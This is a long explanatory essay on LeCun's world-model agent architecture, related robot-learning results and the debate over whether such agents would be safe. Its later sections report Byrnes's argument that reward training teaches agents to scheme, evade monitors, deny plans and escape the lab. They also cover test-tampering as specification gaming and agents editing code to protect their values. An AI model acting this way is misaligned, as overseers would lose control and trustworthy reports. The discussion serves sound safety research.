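IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC is the trainable cost, or critic. Each is a weighted sum of terms, and each term gives the agent one drive. To train the critic, the agent takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and moves the critic's prediction for the old state closer to that cost.

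LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent the agent from drifting toward bad behavior. But the configurator sets the weights u and v, so only the terms themselves are fixed, and a term with a weight near zero has almost no influence. LeCun acknowledges part of this problem, warning that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make basic drives and safety limits hard to control. He would leave the more flexible adjustments to the critic.

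The intrinsic cost does much the same job as Byrnes's steering subsystem. However, LeCun compares it to the amygdala, which Byrnes places among the parts of the brain that learn rather than in the steering subsystem. LeCun describes all the parallels with the brain as somewhat speculative.

### Choosing a plan by its predicted cost

To plan, the agent feeds sequences of actions into the world model, adds up the costs of the predicted states for each sequence, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total. In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot with a low battery is some way from its charger. Its intrinsic cost includes battery shortage, with a weight of 1, and impact, with a weight of 2. Its critic forecasts later battery shortage, also with a weight of 1. The robot looks two steps ahead.

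| Plan | Step 1: shortage, impact, forecast | Cost | Step 2: shortage, impact, forecast | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.5, 0, 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6, 0, 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Short route through a crowd | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Long route, no crowd | 0.6, 0, 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7, 0, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The robot picks the long route, carries out only the first action, then observes the result and plans again. Without the critic, the totals would be 1.1 for staying put, 1.8 for the short route and 1.3 for the long one, so the robot would sit still until its battery died. The benefit of charging doesn't show up in the intrinsic cost within two steps.

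Putting the evaluator inside the agent also lets LeCun's agent evaluate states it has only imagined. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, so the agent can find out how much reward an action brings only by taking it. Because every module in LeCun's design is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the evaluator's total score, then adjust the action accordingly. LeCun concedes that this may work badly for either-or choices, such as turning left or right at a fork, and that the agent would then need another kind of search.

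LeCun wants the world model to work at several levels of detail because planning a long task one motor command at a time would be impractical. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. An observer can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and fry the batter, but can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead. A high-level plan would set subgoals, such as properly mixed batter, and a lower level would find movements that meet them.

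Planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model. LeCun therefore adds a reactive mode, in which a policy chooses an action from the current state without using the world model or the cost. An agent could run several such policies at once but plan only one complex task at a time, as people seem to. Once the agent has planned a good sequence of actions, it can train a policy to reproduce it, much as a new driver's deliberate movements become automatic. *LeWAM* (2026) implements a version of both modes in one network, which can act directly or use its predictions to choose among sampled actions.

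### How much a learner gets from prediction

LeCun's main reason for training the world model by prediction is that prediction provides much more information than rewards or human labels do. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, estimate that a reward gives a learner a few bits, and only for some samples, that a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits, and that predicting hidden parts of a video gives millions.

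These figures measure the amount of information, not its usefulness. A video of a street contains an enormous amount of information about how leaves flutter, which is no use for crossing the road. To avoid having to predict such details, LeCun proposes a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns one piece of video into a list of numbers and does the same for the piece to be predicted. A predictor then tries to compute the second list from the first. Because the training error compares lists rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out details like the leaves. But the error could also be zero if the encoder produced the same list for every video, so training needs an extra mechanism to keep the lists informative.

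The estimate supports LeCun's claim that reward plays a relatively minor part in training the world model. It is much weaker evidence of how well the finished agent will act, and robots provide a better test of that.

### Dreamer

The best-known agents that plan or practice with a learned world model come from a different line of research, which includes the Dreamer agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. A Dreamer agent compresses images into a compact state and learns to predict the next state and the reward. An actor and a critic then train on sequences that the world model generates, so most of the trial and error happens without interacting with the environment.

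In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner and colleagues applied the third version of Dreamer to more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human play to copy. The researchers gave it one point for each of 12 milestones, such as making a wooden pickaxe and finding iron ore. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of people playing and collected diamonds without practicing in the real game.

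Dreamer receives a reward signal for each task, learns to predict it, and uses the predictions to evaluate imagined futures. This achieves much of what LeCun wants from an internal cost module without hardwiring one. When the task changes, the agent can keep its model of how the world behaves, but it must learn a new reward predictor and retrain its actor and critic.

### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

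Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, used LeCun's approach to prediction on robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video, then froze it. On top of it they trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, using under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of how the arm moved. The video was not labeled with rewards or with success or failure.

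To give the robot a task, the researchers show it a picture of the desired result. The system samples many sequences of movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and measures how far that encoding is from the goal picture's. It then samples again around the best sequences, and after several rounds the arm carries out the first movement of the best one. The researchers tested this on arms in two labs that were absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. The table gives average success rates.

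| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The team also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded at picking up and placing an object. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting encodings rather than images, although V-JEPA 2 is still slow for movements of at most 13 centimeters.

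The researchers did an important part of the planning in these trials. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. In LeCun's design, setting these goals is the configurator's job. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

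A successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), needs less of this help. It can pick up and place an object given only a single picture of the final result. The work comes from Meta's FAIR laboratory, where LeCun used to work, though he is not an author. The team trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours that also record the robot's actions. Larger models succeeded more often on the real robot. Those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping something, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

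Changing how a world model structures its predictions can improve it, as can making it larger. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organizes its predictions around objects, had an overall success rate of 86.1% on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of the 2025 model. For placing an object, the rates were 76.7% and 0%.

In V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA and Slot-JEPA, a person supplies the goal for each task, and distance from that goal replaces the cost module. None of the three has a fixed set of drives or a critic that forecasts them. They are good evidence that a world model trained without reward can guide a robot, but they do not test LeCun's intrinsic cost.

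### When better prediction fails to improve planning

Even if prediction is the main source of learning, better predictors don't always make better planners. Lambert and colleagues found in 2020 that prediction accuracy and control performance are only loosely related, and that a world model with lower prediction error can control an agent worse. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA that learns directly from pixels. One possible reason is that an error about a small part of the scene, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding a cup, can ruin the plan.

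Zholus and colleagues, however, found that prediction error was strongly correlated with planning success. The findings are compatible because Zholus and colleagues measured errors over imagined sequences, in which small mistakes accumulate, and compared models of very different sizes. An engineer can probably use this measure to decide whether a much larger model is worth training, but a slight improvement in predicting the next frame is weak evidence that a robot will perform better.

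Some of the mismatch comes from the evaluator. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) points out that planning requires ranking possible futures by progress toward the goal, while training teaches only short-range prediction. JEPA planners typically rank futures by how close their encodings are to the goal's. In a maze, that can favor a spot near the exit but behind a wall over a more distant one on the right path. *Progress-JEPA* adds a measure of progress learned from demonstrations, so its evaluator is partly learned. The design of the cost module therefore matters even when the world model is good.

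### Changing goals without relearning the world

Separating the world model from the evaluator should let an agent take on new goals with little new learning. Lowering the delivery robot's weight on impact from 2 to 1 cuts the total for the short route from 2.1 to 1.6, so the robot now goes through the crowd, though it has learned nothing new about corridors or crowds. The rats that stopped pressing for pellets they had come to dislike show the same flexibility. LeCun also suggests that people have a single, configurable world model somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, so that what they learn in one task is available in others.

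The world model may carry over when the mixture of costs changes, but a critic that has learned to forecast the old mixture will be wrong about the new one, and so will any policy that copies old plans. LeCun's agent would have to fall back on slow planning until the critic and policy had adapted.

Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, tested when general knowledge is worth having if memory is limited. Their simulated agent moves through a branching tree with a reward at the end of some branches. A model-free component learns from reward, while a model-based one can track only a few possible transitions. One strategy is to track the transitions that have led to reward. The other is to track those nearest the start, which are useful for reaching any destination. After 200 rounds the reward moves.

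Tracking reward generally did better while the reward stayed in place, but general knowledge did better just after it moved. In one tree, with memory for four transitions, reward tracking took about 25 rounds to overtake it again. With enough memory, the difference disappeared. The benefit of a general world model therefore depends on how often goals change, and a machine that does one job for years may gain little from it. The simulation also makes the change of goal easy to notice, because it resets the reward learner's values when the reward moves.

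Farrell and Toyoizumi liken the model-based component to the cortex and the reward learner to the structures below it. Their subcortex is a simple learner that receives reward from the environment. Byrnes also places reward learners below the cortex, in the striatum, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. But in his account the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is rewarding, and Farrell and Toyoizumi's model has no equivalent of them.

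### Agents with internal drives

A few engineers have started from drives instead of world models. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instrumental learning, in which an agent learns which actions lead to reward, from Pavlovian learning, in which it learns which cues predict good or bad outcomes whatever it does. Most artificial agents have only instrumental learning. An agent with Pavlovian learning can back away from a cue that has preceded bad outcomes, even if it has not yet learned what to do about them.

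The same group built a fuller version in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a team of agents, such as drones, searching for a hidden target among obstacles and in areas without GPS. Radio signals tied to particular places serve as the cues. Each agent combines learned reactions to those cues with habits and with planning in a learned model, and relies more on whichever of habit or planning has recently predicted better. A "motivational gate" adds a penalty as the battery runs down or the mission runs late. Shan and colleagues report that the agents learned faster and operated more safely than standard reinforcement learners.

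The gate is a modest example of what LeCun means by an intrinsic cost, because its designers wrote the rule and learning doesn't change it. The Pavlovian component, however, learns its values from experience. Guidi and colleagues associate Pavlovian control with the amygdala, the insula (a region of cortex) and part of the striatum, and Byrnes counts all three as learners. The experiments also simulate only one kind of search, which is far from general intelligence.

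### Animals as an existence proof

Supporters of the design can also point out that it already works in animals. Infants learn within their first year that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported objects fall, and LeCun notes that they learn this mostly by watching. This is strong evidence that a physical system can learn the basics of the world quickly and with little reward.

The human brain shows that some design is enough for general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence for any one blueprint. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already had well over a decade of practice at seeing and moving, and may have been born with useful detectors like those in Ullman's model of infants. LeCun and Byrnes both appeal to the brain but draw the boundary between the evaluator and the learned parts in different places, and an engineer who copies the wrong division has no guarantee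 of reaching general intelligence.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton give reward a much larger role. *Reward is enough* (2021), which they wrote with two colleagues, argues that maximizing reward could give rise to all the abilities associated with intelligence. LeCun's paper cites *Reward is enough* and disputes its claim. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They say future agents should instead learn from long streams of their own experience.

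One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with around 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. The example is impressive, but theorem proving is an easy case for the argument because a computer can check a formal proof with certainty, while no such check exists for an agent that runs a school or a farm.

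Silver and Sutton propose that rewards in those cases come from measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A network would combine the measurements into a reward that suits a user's goal, and change how it combines them when the user is dissatisfied. Their reward function is therefore partly learned and can change, which they also consider an advantage for safety. LeCun, however, wants the intrinsic cost to stay as its designers made it. Silver and Sutton agree with him that agents should plan with world models, but they disagree about how much of an agent's ability comes from pursuing reward and how much from predicting what it observes.

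### The money behind the approach

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. These models have since gone well beyond the "very limited forms of reasoning" described in the 2022 paper. Investors have had little to judge world models by, because the leading companies, including AMI Labs, were saying almost nothing about their products in September, according to Begeek's *World models* (2026). Even some partners and suppliers did not know exactly what the companies were working on.

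The Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, is making a similar bet with closer ties to neuroscience. In February 2026 it committed more than $1 billion over a decade to a brain-inspired AGI program under Dileep George. George earlier co-founded Vicarious, which modeled a vision system on the visual cortex and used it to solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. He has also studied how the hippocampus could learn maps from sequences of experience. Both projects concern the learned world model more than the source of reward. Byrnes, who has also worked for Astera, has focused on the reward side and on whether such an agent could be safe.

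## The dispute over whether such agents would be safe

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) writes that the vast majority of people who want to build such agents either dismiss the idea that AGI could cause human extinction or trust in an easy fix that doesn't stand up to scrutiny. He cites Hawkins, LeCun, Silver and Sutton as examples, and adds that his colleagues at Astera don't all agree with him.

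### Three reasons for confidence

Hawkins argues that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values", a line *Two subsystems* quotes from his book *A Thousand Brains*. He attributes greed, self-preservation and other troublesome motives to the older structures underneath. He wants to reverse-engineer the cortex but not those structures, so the result, in Byrnes's paraphrase, should be about as dangerous as a map lying on a table.

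LeCun accepts that an agent needs drives, and he wants its designers to choose good ones. The designers would build limits on behavior and something like empathy into the intrinsic cost, the part of his design that learning can't change. The agent ranks plans by predicted cost, so it would reject a harmful plan before acting on it. LeCun expects such systems to be "controllable and steerable".

Silver and Sutton would correct the reward function whenever users are unhappy with the results, so designers wouldn't have to get it right the first time. They argue that if a system were rewarded for making paperclips, people would show concern long before it had used up the Earth's resources, and its reward function would change in response.

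### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a cortex alone has no goals, but objects that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins also expects future machines to have some equivalent of the steering subsystem, but he gives little attention to its design, on which the safety of the whole machine depends. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. A later chapter describes an intelligent "we" in the neocortex, hoping for a better future but trapped in a body run by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". A neocortex without goals could not hope for anything. Byrnes's reply is convincing because it relies only on Hawkins's own premises. It does not refute Hawkins's narrower claim, however, since a world model that people merely consult, with no drives attached, might well be safe.

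In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's architecture could lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone first solves a hard problem that LeCun's paper passes over. LeCun's paper offers brief ideas for the intrinsic cost, with no pseudocode and no detailed argument that they would produce empathy. Byrnes thinks an agent built on those ideas would have reason to deceive people and escape their control, because more power would help it satisfy almost any drive. Hardwiring the intrinsic cost doesn't solve this, since a bad cost function would be hardwired too. Byrnes anticipates the reply that a position paper sketches every module briefly, and answers that motivation deserves more care than the rest. That seems right, because a flaw in the intrinsic cost can make an agent pursue the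 wrong goals competently, which is more dangerous than the clumsiness caused by a flaw in perception.

Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton, arguing that a capable agent could interfere with the feedback. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward when people approve of it and kidnaps their families to make them approve. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent could alter people so that they show more happiness and less distress. Byrnes invites readers to propose any reward function for human well-being and promises to explain how an agent could game it.

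Feedback can also mislead when nobody interferes with it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Someone who wants to be healthy might reward an agent for every trip to the gym, and the agent might then keep scheduling trips when the person is injured. Silver and Sutton have in mind cases like this, where a user can notice the problem and correct it. Byrnes accepts that noticing and fixing problems has been good enough for all reinforcement learning research so far, but he expects it to fail once agents can hide the problems.

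### The drives a developer would choose

Byrnes's forecast starts from what developers are likely to put in the steering subsystem. *Two subsystems* sorts the possible drives into those general intelligence requires, other human drives, and drives no animal has ever had.

He thinks curiosity is the drive most likely to be required. An experienced agent trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that information helps. An untrained agent hasn't learned this yet, so it needs an inborn drive to explore. Curiosity alone might leave it studying cloud shapes forever, so it may also need a drive to attend to people, speech or technology. Newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that turns their attention to faces. Developers could perhaps switch such drives off later in training.

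The other human drives include sympathy, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness, along with hunger and the fear of spiders. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't depend on the social drives, because high-functioning sociopaths lack some of them and can still understand mathematics and science and carry out elaborate plans. His evidence is informal, since it is based partly on people he has known, and he thinks even sociopaths have some social instincts. It is still enough to make his point that an agent could understand ethics perfectly well without wanting to act ethically.

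A developer can also invent a drive, such as one to increase the balance of a particular bank account. Byrnes expects most machine learning researchers to do this if asked for a money-making agent. Such a drive is easy to write, and it would work until the agent became clever enough to think of hacking the bank. Another invented drive would be to do whatever a supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to write that one.

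Byrnes predicts that developers will combine the required drives with invented ones and leave out sympathy, because they don't know how the brain implements it and can build a capable agent without it. This forecast of developers' behavior assumes that those who want safe products won't work out the social drives in time.

### When the reward and the critic disagree

Even a well-chosen reward function doesn't determine what an agent will try to do. In the green cake example, learned guesses guided every choice until the first bite, when the hardwired rule first applied. An agent can therefore go wrong in two ways, which Byrnes (2025) distinguishes in *Reward Function Design*.

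Specification gaming happens when the reward function favors something the designer didn't want. In the video game CoastRunners, an agent that was supposed to win a boat race instead got a high score in a way its designers didn't want. A program rewarded for writing code that passes tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Researchers have seen this failure many times, in games and in language models that write code.

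Goal misgeneralization happens when the critic's valuation of a new situation differs from the reward function's. In Byrnes's clearest example, many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though it would produce a strong inborn reward, because they have learned to see addiction as bad. Some people change the reward itself. A person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the high.

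Most people would call these good decisions, but the programmer who wrote the reward function would see an agent ignoring it and then editing it. If the agent's learned values were bad, it could protect them in the same way. Normally the reward corrects the critic after the agent has acted, as happened with the second bite of cake. But if the agent copies itself out of the laboratory, that correction comes too late. Goal misgeneralization has also appeared in small artificial agents, though those examples don't involve anything like a plan to escape.

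### Why punishing lies can teach concealment

Byrnes's central argument, in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), is that all behaviorist reward functions will eventually produce agents that scheme, meaning agents that act docile while looking for a chance to do serious harm. A reward function is behaviorist if it responds only to an agent's outward behavior and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a reward model that grades a language model's answers. Byrnes takes the term from the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts, and he argues that nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist.

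Developers may intend to subtract 5 points for each lie, but their monitor can subtract points only for the lies it detects. Both rules produce the same numbers during training. In a hypothetical case, an agent might gain 1 extra point by breaking a rule and be penalized only when the monitor detects it.

| Kind of rule-breaking | How often the monitor notices | Average reward, penalty of 5 | Average reward, penalty of 20 |
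|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | Always | −4 | −19 |
| Quiet | 1 time in 10 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Where the monitor never checks | Never | 1 | 1 |

The critic learns to forecast these rewards. If it rated all rule-breaking the same, it would be wrong about every row, and correcting those errors would train it to tell the rows apart. It would end up rating rule-breaking as bad when the monitor is likely to notice and good otherwise. A penalty of 20 makes quiet rule-breaking a net loss on average only for an agent that can't tell which attempts the monitor will notice, and no penalty of any size changes the result in the last row.

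Byrnes doubts that an agent would learn "follow the rules" instead of "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" just because the first is simpler. He points to MuZero, whose critic can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue. A critic can easily learn such an exception when it improves the forecast. He also suspects that an agent would first learn to avoid getting caught, because the other person's annoyance comes immediately after being caught.

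The next step in the argument is that the agent moves from small, unnoticed offenses to large ones. An agent that can plan may realize that a copy of itself on the internet, free to collect money and computers, would help with almost anything it wants. The copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters if the agent wants to write a great scientific paper, or buy more computing power if it wants to win video games. The agent would also deny having this plan, since admitting it would make the plan less likely to succeed.

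Byrnes calls this argument "not airtight", because learning algorithms seldom find the strategy that earns the most reward. In an earlier and longer version, *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025), he admitted he had long felt confused about the question. Experiments have shown that agents exploit flawed rewards and that critics learn exceptions, but Byrnes relies on reasoning and analogies for the step from minor rule-breaking to a wish to escape. Nobody can test that step directly on a brain-like AGI because none exists.

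### Traps and prisoners

Developers could set traps, usually called honeypots, in which an agent seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, and punish it if it does. This would leave very few cases in the last row of the table. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doesn't expect them to change what the agent wants.

Byrnes gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. One day a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting outside to take the inmates abroad. The prisoner would obviously leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't remove his wish to escape. Byrnes makes the same point about scones. Someone who buys a bad scone learns to inspect the next one more carefully but still likes good scones.

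The analogy is partly circular. The prisoner wanted freedom long before any guard punished him, and other inborn drives keep that wish alive. An agent in training has no such prior desire unless it has learned from earlier successes to enjoy unnoticed rule-breaking. If honeypots were common from the first day, it might have few successes to learn from. Byrnes answers that no developer can catch every subtle case, and that the agent will learn to enjoy unnoticed rule-breaking from the cases they miss.

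### What the commenters objected to

In the comments on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a reader argued that Byrnes demands too much of the monitors, which only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. In the table, this would be an agent that can't predict which quiet offenses the monitor will notice and has no unmonitored place to go. The reader also accused Byrnes of assuming that the scheming AI would have perfect abilities while any AI helping the monitors would be full of weaknesses.

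Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the agent would want, whether or not it ever got the chance to act on it. He compared the agent to a small child who enjoys climbing trees and says he would love to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child off a rocket, but preventing the wish itself would mean keeping him off every hill and play structure. This narrower claim is easier to defend. An agent that would like to escape but never sees a safe opportunity is a schemer by Byrnes's definition, yet it might do useful work for years without harming anyone.

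Byrnes had also written that AI monitors would turn into schemers. The reader answered that a trustworthy human could oversee a weak AI, which could then help oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. Byrnes accepted this counterargument and revised the passage, though he has other reasons for doubting the approach.

The same discussion considered the limited period over which training rewards an agent's actions, perhaps minutes or hours. Seizing power takes longer, so training would reinforce it only if it brought reward within that period. A method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, deliberately uses this limit by training the agent on an overseer's judgment of each step and never on the later outcome. Byrnes thinks MONA would make agents too weak to be useful. He also denies that the training period limits how far ahead a brain-like agent can plan, pointing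 out that his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan. This reply depends on AGI having the kind of foresight Byrnes attributes to people, in which a distant outcome can seem good now. The reader thought these arguments justified saying that scheming might happen, but that "doomed" was too strong.

Another commenter applied the argument to the solution Byrnes hopes for, reward functions that also depend on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human social drives do. The commenter objected that an agent could learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity such a function measures, just as it could learn to fool a monitor. Byrnes partly agreed, since curiosity is a reward that depends on thoughts and he thinks it makes the problem worse. He also says the main weakness of his essay is that it doesn't explain exactly why the argument fails for ordinary people.

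A third suggestion was a cautious reward function, which would estimate the uncertainty in each plan's expected reward and subtract, say, five standard deviations. A familiar plan with an expected reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score 3, while a strange one with an expected reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would score −5. The agent would then have a reason to investigate the strange plan safely before trying it, which answers Byrnes's worry that penalties for unfamiliar plans would also rule out good new ideas. The proposal works only if the uncertainty estimates are right, and Byrnes is concerned about agents that search for places where such estimates are wrong.

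Many readers find it hardest to reconcile the argument with existing AI. Developers routinely train language models on behaviorist rewards, and a fictional optimist in Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence, accuses Byrnes of ignoring the evidence from people and language models. Byrnes answers that these models get most of their ability from imitating human text, and that training on human ratings changes them only slightly. He is less comfortable about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has produced models that lie and cheat. But he doesn't count their lies as scheming, because they are obvious and developers know how to train obvious faults away. A commenter on the essay pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. That could bring language models closer to the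 agents Byrnes fears, or show that they keep human-like goals as they become more capable.

### The objection from shard theory

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption, common in such forecasts, that an agent trained on a reward will make that reward its goal. In a learning algorithm, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it but doesn't specify what the agent should value. People, for example, come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner helped develop shard theory, which describes an agent's values as a collection of learned influences, or shards, each active in the kinds of situation where rewards strengthened it.

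If this is right, looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize is a mistake. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes an essay in which Turner criticizes the common strategy of trying to express what people want precisely in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that function. Turner argues that each step adds a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. A developer could instead use an imperfect reward to build good values, much as parents do.

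The objection, applied to the table of penalties, is that an agent that learned early on to dislike lying might never try it unmonitored, and so never discover that unmonitored lies are rewarded. Byrnes accepts that this can happen and calls it "deliberate incomplete exploration". He gives his own avoidance of cigarettes as an example and cites one of Turner's proposals as another. Byrnes and Turner differ over how far anyone can rely on it. Byrnes compares the critic's steady movement toward the reward function to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". The agent would have to acquire good values before the first rewarded lie, and then understand itself well enough to protect them.

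Turner's original argument was also about algorithms that don't plan, whereas Byrnes's agent plans. A planner that searched for whatever maximized the reward function would have reward as its goal by design. Byrnes's agent evaluates plans with its learned critic, so Turner's point still applies to it in part. But Byrnes's forecast doesn't require the agent to care about reward. An agent that wanted to write a good scientific paper could still benefit from having a copy of itself outside the laboratory. The shard objection is therefore stronger against the claim that agents will seize control of their own reward signal than against the claim that they will want more power.

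Some evidence favors Turner on that narrower point. Anthropic researchers trained versions of Claude in a series of settings leading up to one where it could edit its own reward function, and it almost never did. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis about trained models, because it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. It is hard to tell the two apart by experiment, since an agent that wants reward and one that wants to do the task well will usually behave the same way.

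A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that the reward function is only a starting point and that people would have to teach an AGI over time, as they raise a child. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters but thinks that no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. He cites identical twins, whose personalities are about as similar when they grow up in different families in the same country as when they grow up together. But those twins have ordinary human drives and grow up in broadly similar homes, so the comparison doesn't show how much careful teaching could do for a machine with unusual drives.

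### Shaping desires too much or too little

If continued learning pulls an agent's desires toward the flaws in its reward function, developers could stop that learning at some point. Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from learning desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what someone wants, but trying a new hobby and enjoying it creates a new desire. An AGI must keep learning facts to be useful, but its developers could limit changes to its desires, much as a gosling's idea of its mother stops changing after the first day.

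Byrnes calls too much of this shaping "over-sculpting" and too little "under-sculpting". Over-sculpting leads to specification gaming, because the critic comes to match the reward function, including its mistakes. Under-sculpting leaves the agent with whatever desires it had when the shaping stopped, and these may depend on accidents of training, even on the random numbers used to set it up. Stopping early wouldn't be a safe compromise, because an agent might learn to avoid getting caught before it learned to be honest.

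A developer might try to skip the shaping by finding the agent's learned concept of "human flourishing" and permanently marking it as good. Byrnes once proposed a version of this but has since grown more pessimistic about it. His main concern is that the concept will change as the agent learns. For example, an agent that values helpfulness might consider talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which fits some of what it associates with helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. A person would keep consulting their own inborn reactions until one answer felt right, but an agent without human social drives would have nothing comparable to consult. Byrnes thinks people overestimate how clear such concepts are because they consult these reactions without noticing.

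The agent itself may also prevent changes to its desires. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. An AGI with plans for the distant future would have the same reason to protect its desires, and it could do so by editing its own code. That would be welcome if its desires were good, but disastrous otherwise. Byrnes considers the tendency to protect one's desires strong but not inevitable, since people often welcome how their values change with age.

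In 2025 Byrnes also used the trade-off to explain human kindness. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he agrees to have a distant planet of peaceful aliens destroyed. He would refuse even though nobody would find out. He suggested that compassion develops around other people and that the brain pauses this learning when no one else is there, so people don't learn that distant suffering doesn't matter. A commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep accepting such offers. Byrnes agreed, and said he needed only to show that some people wouldn't.

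*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* partly withdraws the explanation. Byrnes now thinks that pausing changes to an agent's desires produces things like phobias and a dislike of risk, and that kindness toward the aliens depends on a reward that responds to the belief that they are happy. Pausing the changes at the right moment therefore can't fix a reward function that was aimed at the wrong thing. He still finds both sides of the trade-off "intuitively unacceptable". If he had to choose, he would mostly let an agent's desires keep changing, as people's do, and trust the agent to protect the values it considers important.

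## Theories in which reward is not a separate module

Byrnes and LeCun both give the agent a world model and a separate component that evaluates the outcomes the model predicts. Some researchers doubt that brains contain such a component. Their theories put preferences inside the world model, derive reward from a person's current goals, or treat reward signals as evidence about value. Defenders of an inborn reward function can reply to all of these theories that a newborn has no experience and no chosen goals, so something inborn must determine its first preferences.

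### Preferences inside the world model

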